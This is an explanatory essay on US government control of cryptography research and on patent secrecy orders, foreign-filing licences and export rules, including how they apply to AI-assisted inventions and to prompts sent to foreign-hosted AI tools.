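The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the US government's own. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, wanted powers over cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, similar to the powers that atomic energy laws gave the government over nuclear weapon designs. Congress did not grant them, so the NSA could restrain private researchers only through secrecy orders, export rules, some influence over research grants, and persuasion.

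### Why published research alarmed the NSA

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a string of digits that the recipient needs to recover the text. Published research can hurt an eavesdropper in two ways. Foreign governments can adopt a strong cipher once it is published, and the eavesdropper can no longer read their messages. Governments also learn that they need a new cipher when someone publishes a way to break the one they use.

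The NSA also had American codes to protect. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that cipher machines stayed in service for decades. Some in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030. A theoretical paper with no immediate use could therefore still shorten the life of equipment the government planned to keep using.

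The NSA had little competition in cryptography until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". At the time, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Diffie and Hellman proposed systems with two keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it, so a bank can receive secret messages from customers it has never met.

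Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a magazine history of the dispute, quotes an internal NSA account acknowledging that Diffie and Hellman had no access to secret material. The agency considered their technique classified anyway. This was the "born secret" idea again, but no statute applied it to ciphers.

Inman later recalled being puzzled by the academics, because at the time almost nobody bought encryption except governments and drug dealers. He went to California to ask, and the researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them.

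### The order on IBM's cipher

IBM had met this demand early. According to the textbook chapter *Cryptanalysis of DES*, the company built a cipher called Lucifer into a banking system and applied for a patent. The patent office reportedly imposed a secrecy order in 1973, presumably at the NSA's request. If the order covered IBM's main cipher patent, *Block Cipher Cryptographic System* (Feistel, 1974), it lasted little more than a year at most, because that patent was issued on 19 March 1974. Anyone could then read how the cipher combined simple mixing steps with more complicated substitutions, all controlled by the key.

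The NSA had more success when IBM's work became the basis of a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that it settled with IBM on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so removing eight made an exhaustive search 256 times easier. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". But according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a Senate committee had already found that the agency persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, though it found no tampering with the design.

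### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules, which covered cipher devices and related technical data as well as weapons. He gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

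Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal. The lawyer said the university would defend Hellman in court but could not go to prison for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, since Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October 1977 the students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

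Justice Department lawyers shared some of the researchers' doubts. In May 1978 they advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on privately developed cryptographic ideas. They thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed. The department did not publish the opinion, and researchers could not read it until a House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980.

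### Two secrecy orders in April 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, partly with National Science Foundation (NSF) funding. A university foundation applied for a patent in October 1977, and on 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order included no reason, end date or explanation of how to appeal.

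Davida could not easily obey the order. He first heard of it by telephone, while several students in his office listened. It required him to name the people who had seen the work, but the department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. He also worried that if the design leaked, he would have to prove he was not responsible.

The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, appealed to the NSF. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* reported the story, and then the *New York Times* did. Davida received notice on 15 June that the patent office had lifted the order. Inman later explained that middle managers at the NSA had asked for the order, that nobody senior had checked, and that the material had already appeared in print.

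At about the same time as Davida's order, the NSA obtained one on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle had applied to patent in October 1977. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the agency's account of its internal argument over the order. The scrambler used spread spectrum, a technique that spreads a signal over many frequencies. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that so many spread-spectrum systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The research and communications security directorates opposed an order, but the operations directorate wanted one. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

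Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The patent office lifted the secrecy order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that the inventors' publicity agents had used the order as an advertisement, because the NSA's concern suggested that the scrambler was worth buying.

Inman blamed the Davida order on junior staff, but he made the Nicolai decision himself, against the advice of two technical directorates. He said Nicolai's application had gone through a senior review that he had introduced after the publicity over Davida. This account is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the patent office issued the two orders at almost the same time.

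### Inman's case for controls

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and followed it with a public speech in January 1979. He said he did not want to stop private research, but he worried that American scholars would rediscover the NSA's methods of breaking codes and publish them, and that foreign governments would then improve their ciphers.

Inman argued that existing law left large gaps. Export rules covered equipment and information closely tied to it, but in his view they did not stop anyone from publishing inside the United States. Secrecy orders applied only to patent applicants. Inman said that Davida would have avoided an order by publishing in a journal. He meant this as a defence against the charge that the NSA had interfered with academic freedom, because he believed a patent applicant intends to share an invention only for profit.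 Davida replied that most of any profit would have gone to the university, which could have spent it on research.

The controls Inman proposed were narrower in some respects than those in the Invention Secrecy Act. They would cover only a central core of critical information. Unlike the Act, they would require the government to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special court. The government would also have to pay prompt and full compensation to anyone who lost money.

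Hellman thought that even narrow controls would do more harm than good. He argued that most advanced countries already had secure cipher equipment and the rest were catching up. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate, an outsider's guess, that the NSA could decode only 4 per cent of the messages it intercepted. His main point, which did not depend on that estimate, was that the United States had the most to lose from weak encryption because it was the most computerised country in the world.

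According to the NSA's internal history, a panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law or ask for voluntary cooperation. He tried to get a law passed, but the bill was "dead on arrival" because both Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls.

### The dispute over research grants

The NSA also tried to influence which research the government paid for. In April 1977 two of its officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had already checked and found no such directive. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals but would not let it reject them without giving reasons.

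The NSA had already approved the most important proposal under this review, a grant application from Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the agency's history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman later devised RSA, the first practical public-key cipher. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 readers wrote to MIT for a copy of the technical report.

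In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of a new proposal. Inman telephoned the next day and offered NSA funding for them. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA might classify the results. The NSF approved the grant that December on the condition that he show it any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing them.

### The 1980 House report

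The House Committee on Government Operations published its report on 22 December 1980, after hearings at which Inman, Davida and Kahn testified. The committee found that the secrecy system was "heavily weighted against private inventors", who had to choose between publishing without a patent and applying for one at the risk of being silenced. Most orders did not affect private inventors. In fiscal year 1979 the patent office sent defence agencies 4,829 of the 107,409 applications it received, and it issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already bore security markings when they arrived.

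The committee also found that Congress had never explained why the country needed secrecy orders in peacetime. President Truman's national emergency of 1950 had kept old orders in force without annual review until March 1979. The legal test for imposing a secrecy order was looser than the one for classifying government documents, which required a reasonable expectation of damage to national security.

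In Davida's case, the committee did not accept a middle manager's mistake as an excuse, because the Act makes the head of the agency responsible. It also questioned whether the NSA should have seen such an application. If the NSF held a property interest in an invention, the committee thought only the NSF could ask for a secrecy order on it, so the patent office should not have sent such applications to the defence agencies. However, nobody had settled whether the limited rights that usually come with a research grant count as a property interest.

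The committee found no law that gave the NSA authority over private cryptographic research, and no basis for treating such ideas as secret from the moment they are conceived. It praised the agency, however, for reducing the number of its secrecy orders. The NSA had cancelled 62 in a single year and had only seven left. Six of these covered inventions from the 1930s, including work by William Friedman, the government's leading codebreaker. The army had never filed patent applications for two of Friedman's other inventions because it considered them too sensitive even for a secret application.

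The committee recommended that the NSA's director personally decide every request for a secrecy order, that the State Department rewrite the export rules, and that the NSF refuse any NSA review on security grounds. Congress did not change the basic test for a secrecy order.

### Voluntary review

By then Inman's third option, voluntary cooperation, was under discussion. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists from professional societies. Baum, Davida's former chancellor, chaired it. None of the academics had security clearance, so the group agreed to assume, without seeing the evidence, that publication could sometimes endanger the country. One observer, the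 mathematician Cipher Deavours, complained that few members knew any cryptology.

The group considered making review compulsory but decided against it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. In February 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial:

- Authors would send papers to the NSA at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
- The agency would reply promptly and explain any request for changes, deletions or delay as far as it could.
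- An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in computer science from its applications, since a programmer could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher almost overnight. He feared that the government would later make the scheme compulsory and cite the group's report as evidence of the need for controls. He also thought spies who tapped unprotected business computers were a greater danger to the country than published papers.

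Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that authors had submitted 35 papers under the scheme by 1982, while Wallerstein puts the number at about 46. Both say that the NSA objected to parts of only two, and Wallerstein adds that the authors and the agency resolved both cases amicably. By January 1988 the total had passed 500. The NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had withheld work at its request.

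The NSA was not entirely satisfied, because it saw papers at the same time as the journals did and worried that a "blockbuster" might reach other readers before its own reviewers understood the danger. Wallerstein also doubted that the model would suit other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency that understood the subject thoroughly.

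Inman recalled that the review "fell apart" after about a decade, as the uses of cryptography multiplied. In the 1990s the government relied on export rules to restrict encryption. In 2026 the NSA appealed to researchers again, asking for pauses in AI code-breaking research.

### The order on an Israeli invention

In 1986 Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, worked with Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat on a way to prove identity. Someone who gives a shop a password or card number has to trust the shop not to reuse it. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, their paper, describes how to prove knowledge of a secret number without revealing anything about it.

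In a simplified version, a smart card holds a secret number and publishes its square, using a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from the square. To identify itself, the card picks a random number and sends that number's square to the shop. The shop then asks for either the random number or the random number multiplied by the secret. It can check either answer against the two squares, and neither answer alone reveals the secret. An impostor can prepare for one request but not both, so it fails half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of surviving twenty rounds.

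The inventors applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. That summer they presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at a world congress of mathematicians in Berkeley. On 6 January 1987, three days before the end of the six-month review period, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The inventors, three Israelis, had to report every foreigner who had seen the work, which meant nearly all their colleagues. "I was born in Israel, raised in Israel and educated in Israel," Shamir said in an Associated Press story reposted to an online discussion group (Outerbridge, *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*, 1987).

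Shamir had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, and he told the organisers they would have to destroy their copies. The organisers alerted colleagues, scientists at Bell Labs telephoned people they knew, and a *New York Times* reporter began to ask questions. The order was lifted within two days. The NSA had no comment, but Shamir believed it had intervened, and he thanked its staff when he gave his talk in May.

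The official explanation was that the inventors were not Americans. According to the patent office's 1991 description of its practice, the Army should never have seen an application whose inventors were all foreign. Landau traces the mistake to the phrase "potential military applications", which, like the drone on the last page of the Pittsburgh company's application, obliged the office to send the case to every defence agency. The Army's reviewers apparently did not know that the work was foreign or already public.

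Some cryptographers might have preferred the NSA to review all such patents, since its staff knew the field. Landau disagrees, because in another case the NSA might want secrecy and the Army might object.

### Whether the controls worked

The secrecy orders did not prevent publication of the most important ideas. Diffie and Hellman published theirs in a journal, and RSA reached thousands of readers through a magazine. The orders instead affected people who had applied for patents, and two of the best-known orders covered work that was already public.

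Publicity evidently helped Davida, Nicolai and Shamir, whose orders all ended within about six months. But these cases are well known because the inventors complained. The NSA cancelled dozens of other orders without a newspaper campaign. An inventor who obeyed in silence would probably not appear in any published account.

A defender of the NSA could point to voluntary review instead. It put almost no burden on most authors, because their papers were going through journal review anyway, and the agency learned what academics were working on. If the withheld research described a way to break a cipher that some government was using, even a year's delay could have been valuable. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing what the research was. The burden was also light because the NSA rarely objected, which is consistent with either a scheme that stopped a few dangerous papers or one that made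 little difference.

Inman later said the damage to the NSA was smaller than he had feared, because foreigners adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected. He attributed the slow adoption to a lack of demand rather than to the controls. He also came to share Hellman's concern about weak commercial security, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

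## Permission to file abroad and the penalties for filing without it

The wartime ban on filing abroad without permission is now in sections 184 to 186 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. It affects far more people than secrecy orders do, because it covers every invention made in the United States, even everyday ones such as kitchen scouring pads.

### How the US rule works

Whether an inventor needs US permission to file abroad first depends on where they made the invention, as Patent Trademark Blog's *Made In USA Inventions* explains. An Indian citizen who invents something in Texas needs permission, while an American who invents something in Toronto does not.

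Inventors can comply by getting a foreign-filing licence or by filing in the United States and waiting six months. If no secrecy order arrives in that time, they no longer need a licence.

Most applicants never have to ask for a foreign-filing licence. The USPTO treats every application on an invention made in the United States as including a request for one, according to *Foreign Filing Licenses*, a section of its manual for examiners. If the security screeners do not flag the application, the office grants the licence and notes it on the filing receipt. The licence takes effect on the date shown there and does not cover anything the applicant filed abroad before then.

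The rule places almost no burden on a company that files at home first. If the company files on 1 March 2027 and receives a filing receipt without a licence, it can still file abroad from 1 September, with half of its twelve-month priority period left.

The rule burdens applicants more when they want to file abroad quickly or first. They can petition for an expedited licence, and those with no US application must attach a copy of the text, which the USPTO keeps as a record of what it licensed. If the office sees no security concern, it normally grants the licence within three business days. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that 6,948 of these petitions a year will come from people with no US application and 199 from people who have one. The standard fee is $235. Many of the petitioners with no US application are presumably companies that prefer to file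 first in another country, such as foreign firms with American laboratories.

### What a licence covers

Applicants often add material to the foreign version of an application, and the licence may not cover it. If the screeners did not need to refer the US application to a defence agency, the applicant gets a broad licence, which allows new examples, comparisons and explanations as long as they do not change the general nature of the invention in a way that would have required a referral. It would not cover added technical data on weapons or nuclear technology. If the application did need a referral, the licence is normally narrow, and any new subject matter needs its own licence.

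The Pittsburgh robot company from the earlier example could have left the drone out of its US application and received a broad licence. With that licence, it could have described a second type of gripper in its German application, but it would probably have needed another licence to add a page on how to strike a vehicle from the air.

The office can revoke a licence at any time by writing to the applicant, usually because further review has shown that a defence agency should see the application. The applicant can leave existing foreign applications in place but cannot file more without a licence until the six months have passed. After that, only a secrecy order can stop further filings.

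A licence also replaces the export permission that an applicant might otherwise need to send technical details abroad for a foreign patent application. It does not cover sending them abroad for other reasons, such as having a firm in another country draft a US application.

### The penalties

Under section 185, anyone who files abroad without a required licence loses the right to a US patent on the invention. The same applies to anyone who consents to the filing or helps with it. Section 185 does not affect foreign patents, so it does not deter an inventor who wants a patent only in Germany. Section 186 makes a wilful breach a crime, even for that inventor, with the same maximum penalties as breaking a secrecy order (a $10,000 fine and two years in prison).

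An examiner who notices a suspiciously early foreign application must refer the case to the office's licensing staff. Competitors also help enforce the rule. A company accused of infringing a patent has good reason to check when the owner filed abroad, because a missing licence may end the lawsuit.

Harold Frediani lost a patent this way. He had invented a method of controlling titrations, in which a chemist measures a substance by adding another to it in small amounts. He filed a US application in March 1951 and a fuller one on 22 November 1952. Without a licence, he also filed in Britain two weeks before the second application and in West Germany two days after it. When Frediani and the company with exclusive rights to the patent sued a competitor, they argued that the six months had started in March 1951 and had ended well before he filed abroad.

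In *Beckman Instruments Inc v. Coleman Instruments Inc* (1964), the Seventh Circuit held the patent invalid. The second application contained new material, so its own six months had to pass before that material could be filed abroad without a licence. Otherwise, an inventor could file an incomplete description, wait six months, and then send the essential details abroad before any official had seen them. The court had no direct evidence that Frediani had made the invention in the United States, but thought this a reasonable inference from the circumstances.

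The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals (CCPA) took this reasoning further in *In re Gaertner* (1979). Gaertner had applied for a US patent on a class of herbicides in June 1974. Almost a year later, his company filed in nine other countries and added one more worked example, which used a well-known chemical. The company needed no licence for the original text, which had been on file for more than six months. But the CCPA held that the added example did need one, and it upheld the rejection of Gaertner's new US application, which contained the same example.

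Gaertner argued that a skilled chemist could have worked out the rest from the original application. The court replied that security screeners do not read applications as skilled chemists, and that Congress had not let applicants decide what was harmless. The USPTO acknowledged in a notice that, after this ruling, an applicant could lose a patent over added information that had nothing to do with national security.

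Congress has since relaxed the rule. Section 184 now allows the kind of additions that a broad licence permits, so one more herbicide example would probably cause no trouble today. Section 185 also no longer invalidates an issued patent for lack of a licence if the failure to get one was an error and the patent discloses nothing covered by section 181, the secrecy order provision.

Lawyers do not all describe this exception the same way. *I Forgot! Retroactive Foreign Filing License Petitions for U.S. Inventors* (Burgy and Lewis, 2023) cites a 2016 California decision for the view that a patent is invalid only if the failure was not an error *and* the invention concerns national security. On that view, someone who deliberately ignored the rule for an unrelated invention would keep the patent. The statute's wording is stricter, because the owner keeps the patent only if the failure was an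 error and the invention does not concern national security.

### Permission after the fact

An applicant who has mistakenly filed abroad without a licence can ask for a retroactive one. The petition must list every country where the applicant filed and the date of each filing. It must also include a sworn statement or formal declaration explaining how the error happened and stating that the invention was not under a secrecy order when it was filed abroad, that it is not under one now, and that the applicant sought the licence diligently after discovering the problem.

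The office wants facts, not just an assertion that someone made a mistake. People with first-hand knowledge should explain what led to each filing, with copies of letters or instructions where necessary. Gaertner's petition failed partly because he did not supply verified facts and partly because his account did not suggest that the filings were inadvertent. An applicant whose petition fails gets at least 30 days to try again. The USPTO expects 144 of these petitions a year and estimates that each takes four hours, compared with half an hour for an ordinary licence.

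A retroactive licence can save a patent years after an unlicensed foreign filing. On 8 January 1959, Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing (now 3M) asked for a licence to file abroad for an improved scouring pad it had invented. The patent office granted the licence on 5 February, but the company's patent lawyers in Chicago had already sent applications to five countries between 19 and 24 January. Nobody noticed until December 1964, when the company was suing Norton for infringement and had to answer questions about its foreign filings. It applied for a retroactive licence within about a week and got one on 8 January 1965.

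The trial judge thought the licence came too late, because the office had issued the patent in 1960 and a licence could not revive an invalid patent. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company v. Norton Company* (1966). It found no such time limit in the statute and treated the licence as if the company had received it before filing abroad. It distinguished Frediani's case because nobody there had obtained a licence of either kind. The gap was even longer in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Microtron Corporation* (1967). Union Carbide had filed in Canada in October 1953 and obtained a licence for that filing in February 1966, after it had sued. The Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling that the licence cured the defect.

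The America Invents Act, a 2011 reform of patent law, made retroactive licences slightly easier to get. Applicants who petitioned before 16 September 2012 had to state that their error in filing abroad without a licence occurred without deceptive intent. Later applicants must still show an error but don't have to make that statement. The change probably makes little difference to someone who knowingly skipped the licence, since a deliberate choice is hard to describe as an error.

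### An example: one invention, three countries

Other countries also have first-filing rules, under which an inventor must file or get clearance at home before filing elsewhere. These rules can conflict when people in several countries invent something together.

A hypothetical company has an engineer in California, another in Bengaluru and a third in Beijing. In February 2027, over several video calls, they devise a way to train a language model with a third less computing power. The engineer in California works out how to choose the training data, the one in Bengaluru works out when to change the mix, and the one in Beijing finds a test for when to stop training. The three parts save computing power only when used together.

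The American rule, Section 184, covers inventions made in the United States, India's covers people who live in India, and China's requires a confidentiality examination (a security review) of inventions completed in China. Section 184 does not say how much of the work must happen in the United States. Under the patent office's 1991 practice on secrecy reviews, one American inventor was enough, so the Californian's contribution may well be enough too. The company's lawyers could argue that the engineers did not complete the method in Beijing, but relying on that would be risky.

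If the company files first in the United States, India or China without clearance from the other two countries, it breaks both of those countries' rules. An international application, which lets an applicant seek patents in many countries through one filing, does not solve the problem because the company must still submit it to some office first. Under US rules, it counts as a foreign filing unless that office is the USPTO.

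The company therefore needs clearance from at least two of the three governments before it files anywhere. It could proceed as follows:

1. On Monday 1 March, it sends the full draft to the USPTO and asks for an expedited licence. If all goes well, the licence arrives by Thursday.
2. It uses the licence, which covers sending technical details abroad for a foreign application, to send the draft to India and ask for permission there.
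3. Once India agrees, it files first in China and asks for the confidentiality examination.
4. When China clears the invention, it files in the United States and India, within twelve months of the Chinese filing.

This order makes sense if China's review is the slowest, because the company gets a filing date before the review ends. If India's review were slower, the company could get clearance from the other two countries and then file first in India. AIPPI (2016), an international association of intellectual property specialists, notes that some countries do not offer such permission and that its cost and delay vary widely. If the third engineer had worked in a country without a permission procedure, the company might have had to file there first.

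Even this plan has a weakness, because in step 1 the company sends a description of the Beijing engineer's work to an American government office before China has reviewed it. If the company goes to China first, it sends the Californian's work to a Chinese office without an American licence. One office has to see the whole invention before the others do, so patent lawyers in all three countries would need to check that the request for clearance does not itself break a secrecy or export law.

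If each part were useful by itself, the company could avoid some of this by filing the data-selection method in the United States, the mixing schedule in India and the stopping test in China, then combining them after all three governments had cleared their parts. But the parts work only together, so three separate applications might produce three weak patents.

The rules also protect less than they appear to, because even if the United States imposed a secrecy order on the method, one of its inventors is in Beijing and already knows how it works.

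### When an AI model helps with the invention

Many engineers now work with AI models that run on servers in other countries. Suppose an engineer in California asks a model hosted in Ireland for ways to cut training costs, tests three of its suggestions and develops one into a working method. Section 184 does not specify whether the engineer made that invention in California, Ireland or both.

The best guide is the law on who counts as an inventor. Inventorship depends on conception, which the law firm Sterne Kessler, quoting an old case, describes as forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. In 2022 the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor. The USPTO's guidance of February 2024 used a test that courts had designed for disputes between human co-inventors to decide whether a person had contributed significantly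 enough compared with the AI. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) reports that the office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks only whether a human conceived the invention.

If a model is just a tool, the location of its servers should not matter. The American rule applies because the engineer formed the idea in California. By the same reasoning, an engineer in Toronto who uses a model in Virginia has not made an invention in the United States. This seems the most sensible answer, but the 2025 guidance is about who the inventor is, not where the invention was made, and it does not bind the courts.

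The answer is less clear if the model produces the complete method and the engineer merely recognises that it is good, because a court might then find that no human conceived the invention. The Federal Circuit has yet to decide how much conception requires in such cases, according to IPWatchdog. A US patent is not valid without a human inventor, so the main penalty for unlicensed foreign filing, loss of the US patent, would have no effect.

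### Whether a prompt sends an invention abroad

The other problem is that a description of an invention can leave the United States before anyone files an application. This happens if an engineer or patent attorney, searching for earlier patents or drafting the application, pastes the description into an AI tool whose servers are in another country.

Describing an invention in a prompt to an AI tool does not by itself break section 184, which covers applications for patents and similar rights. But it may break export law. USPTO (2024), a guidance notice on the use of AI tools in patent and trademark work, warns that data entered into a tool with foreign servers may be exported, possibly in violation of export rules or a secrecy order. Even if the servers are in the United States, use of the system by foreign nationals may count as a deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology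 to a foreign national inside the country. The provider might also keep the description, train a model on it or expose it in a data breach.

A foreign-filing licence covers only exports made for the purpose of filing abroad. Suppose an attorney has a licence for an invention and uses a drafting tool hosted in Frankfurt. The licence should cover the export if the attorney is drafting a German application, but not if the attorney is using the same tool and text to draft a US application. The USPTO had made this distinction by 2008, when the concern was sending descriptions to drafters in other countries, and repeated it in the 2024 notice. For the US application, the attorney needs an export licence only if export law controls the technology.

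The notice creates no new duties and does not have the force of law. It advises practitioners to understand a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and security before they use it. This advice is reasonable for an attorney with a finished invention, but it comes late for many AI companies, whose engineers may have discussed the idea with a model for months before an attorney hears of it.

The USPTO has not replaced the April 2024 notice's advice on foreign servers, and its *Artificial Intelligence Resources* still lists the notice as current. However, parts of the notice rely on inventorship guidance that the office later withdrew. An attorney can therefore still follow the notice's export warnings but should ignore its instruction to check whether a human made a "significant contribution" to each claim.

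## Export controls and the exclusion for published information

The export rules behind those warnings mostly stop applying to a technology once its owner makes it public. A company may therefore need a licence to email a controlled design to an engineer in Shanghai, but not to post it on a public website where the same engineer could read it.

### Two sets of export rules

The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and most ordinary commercial goods. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. An exporter first has to work out which set applies. *Part 734*, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines the scope of the EAR, excludes anything that the State Department alone controls.

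The arms rules are much stricter than the EAR. An exporter needs permission to send technical data on a listed weapon to almost any country. But an item can be "subject to" the EAR and still need no licence. To find out whether it needs one, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

The EAR and the ITAR both cover information as well as objects. In the EAR, "technology" broadly means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Emailing it to someone in Munich is an export, and so is explaining it to them by telephone. A deemed export happens inside the United States, for example when an engineer in Texas describes a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office, or lets the colleague study drawings that reveal it. The EAR treat this as an export to the colleague's most recent country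 of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR treat it as an export to every country where the colleague holds or has held citizenship. Both treat foreigners with permanent residency in the United States as Americans.

The EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which a computer runs. Under the EAR, storing unclassified technology on a cloud server in Ireland does not count as an export if strong encryption protects the file all the way from sender to recipient and the cloud provider has no key. The company also must not deliberately store the file in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

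### Why most AI training methods need no licence

The Commerce Control List mostly describes things officials can measure, such as the speed of a chip or the precision of a machine tool. It has no general entry for methods of training neural networks, although China's technology export catalogue includes some AI techniques. Technology subject to the EAR but not on the list has the designation EAR99, and the owner can send it to most countries without a licence.

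Suppose a company in Texas finds a way to choose training data that cuts computing costs by a third. It can email the method to a customer in Brazil or explain it to an Indian employee. It needs permission to send the method to Iran, to a recipient on a government blacklist, or to anyone it knows will use it to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Some AI methods do match an entry on the list, usually because they are part of the technology for a listed product. The Commerce Department can also add temporary entries while it decides on a permanent classification. In January 2020 it used this power to control certain software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The entry restricted exports to every country except Canada, but it covered only software with a particular set of features, including a graphical interface for marking the objects.

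### What counts as published

The main exclusion is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Placing it in an open library, handing it out at an open conference or posting it on a public website is enough. A manuscript also qualifies before publication if the author sends it to reviewers, co-authors or conference organisers and intends it to be made public if accepted. A researcher in Boston can therefore send such a manuscript to a referee in Beijing without an export licence.

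A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and whose authors have accepted no secrecy restrictions. It applies to company laboratories as well as universities, but a company loses it by deciding to keep the results proprietary. The exclusion still applies if researchers briefly delay publication to protect patent rights. It also applies if they voluntarily submit their work to government review, like the one the NSA ran for cryptography papers in the 1980s, and follow the outcome.

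The published-information exclusion has two exceptions. Published encryption software remains under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, which now require at most an email telling the government where the code is. The other exception covers computer files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department added it in 2020, when it took over export controls on many firearms from the State Department.

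The ITAR have a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", which includes patents available at any patent office. It is narrower in places, and its fundamental-research provision covers accredited American universities but not company laboratories. The State Department has also maintained that an author needs approval before putting controlled military data into the public domain. In 2015 it proposed adding this requirement to the rules, but it left the requirement out of the changes it issued the next year.

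### One invention from draft to publication

The example of the company from the first section shows how these rules apply over time. The company files a US application on 1 March 2027 for a new method of training a neural network. Its engineers are in the United States, and it keeps the method confidential until the patent office publishes the application.

The draft that the engineers write in January 2027 is unpublished technology in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR, almost certainly as EAR99. The engineers can usually discuss it with foreign colleagues without a licence. If the method were on the control list, the company would have to check each colleague's nationality before they discussed it.

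In February the company emails the draft to a patent attorney in Munich. This is an export, but an EAR99 method needs no licence for Germany. If the technology were listed, the purpose of the email would matter, as it did for the drafting tool in Frankfurt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* excludes from the EAR any application that the patent office has authorised for filing abroad. It also excludes an application sent abroad for a co-inventor's signature up to six months after the US filing, but that exclusion does not cover asking a foreign attorney for advice.

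On 1 March the company files with the USPTO. Filing at home is not an export, but the method remains subject to the EAR because the office keeps the application confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list "patent applications" among technologies that are already published, which could mislead an applicant at this stage, since the regulation excludes only information in applications that are open to the public.

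The foreign-filing licence then arrives with the filing receipt. The safer reading of the rules is that the company can now send the text to the Japanese patent office, but would still need an export licence to send a listed technology to a Japanese customer. Read alone, section 734.10 seems to put the whole application outside the EAR once the foreign-filing licence arrives. But *Part 734* also requires exports not approved under the patent office's rules to comply with the EAR, and the USPTO approves exports only for foreign filing.

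A secrecy order itself acts as an export restriction, and the patent exclusion does not apply while the order covers the application. Some orders still permit filing in 18 countries, and these overlap with the country groups in the Commerce Department's export rules, according to IPWatchdog's *Export Control Issues in U.S. Patent Prosecution* (2024).

After 1 September 2028 the office publishes the application. From then on, the EAR do not apply to anything in it, and a company employee can explain the text to anyone in any country without an EAR licence. The code, the datasets and any settings that the company left out remain unpublished. Giving those settings to a foreign customer is an export, although it would rarely need a licence for an EAR99 method.

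The Pittsburgh robot company faces different steps because its application ends with a page on striking a vehicle from a drone. If that page contains technical data on a weapon on the Munitions List, the company needs State Department permission to show the draft to a foreign employee or send it to almost any foreign attorney. The patent office's licence covers filing abroad in this case too. Publication of the application ends the control.

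### How cryptographers fought the rules

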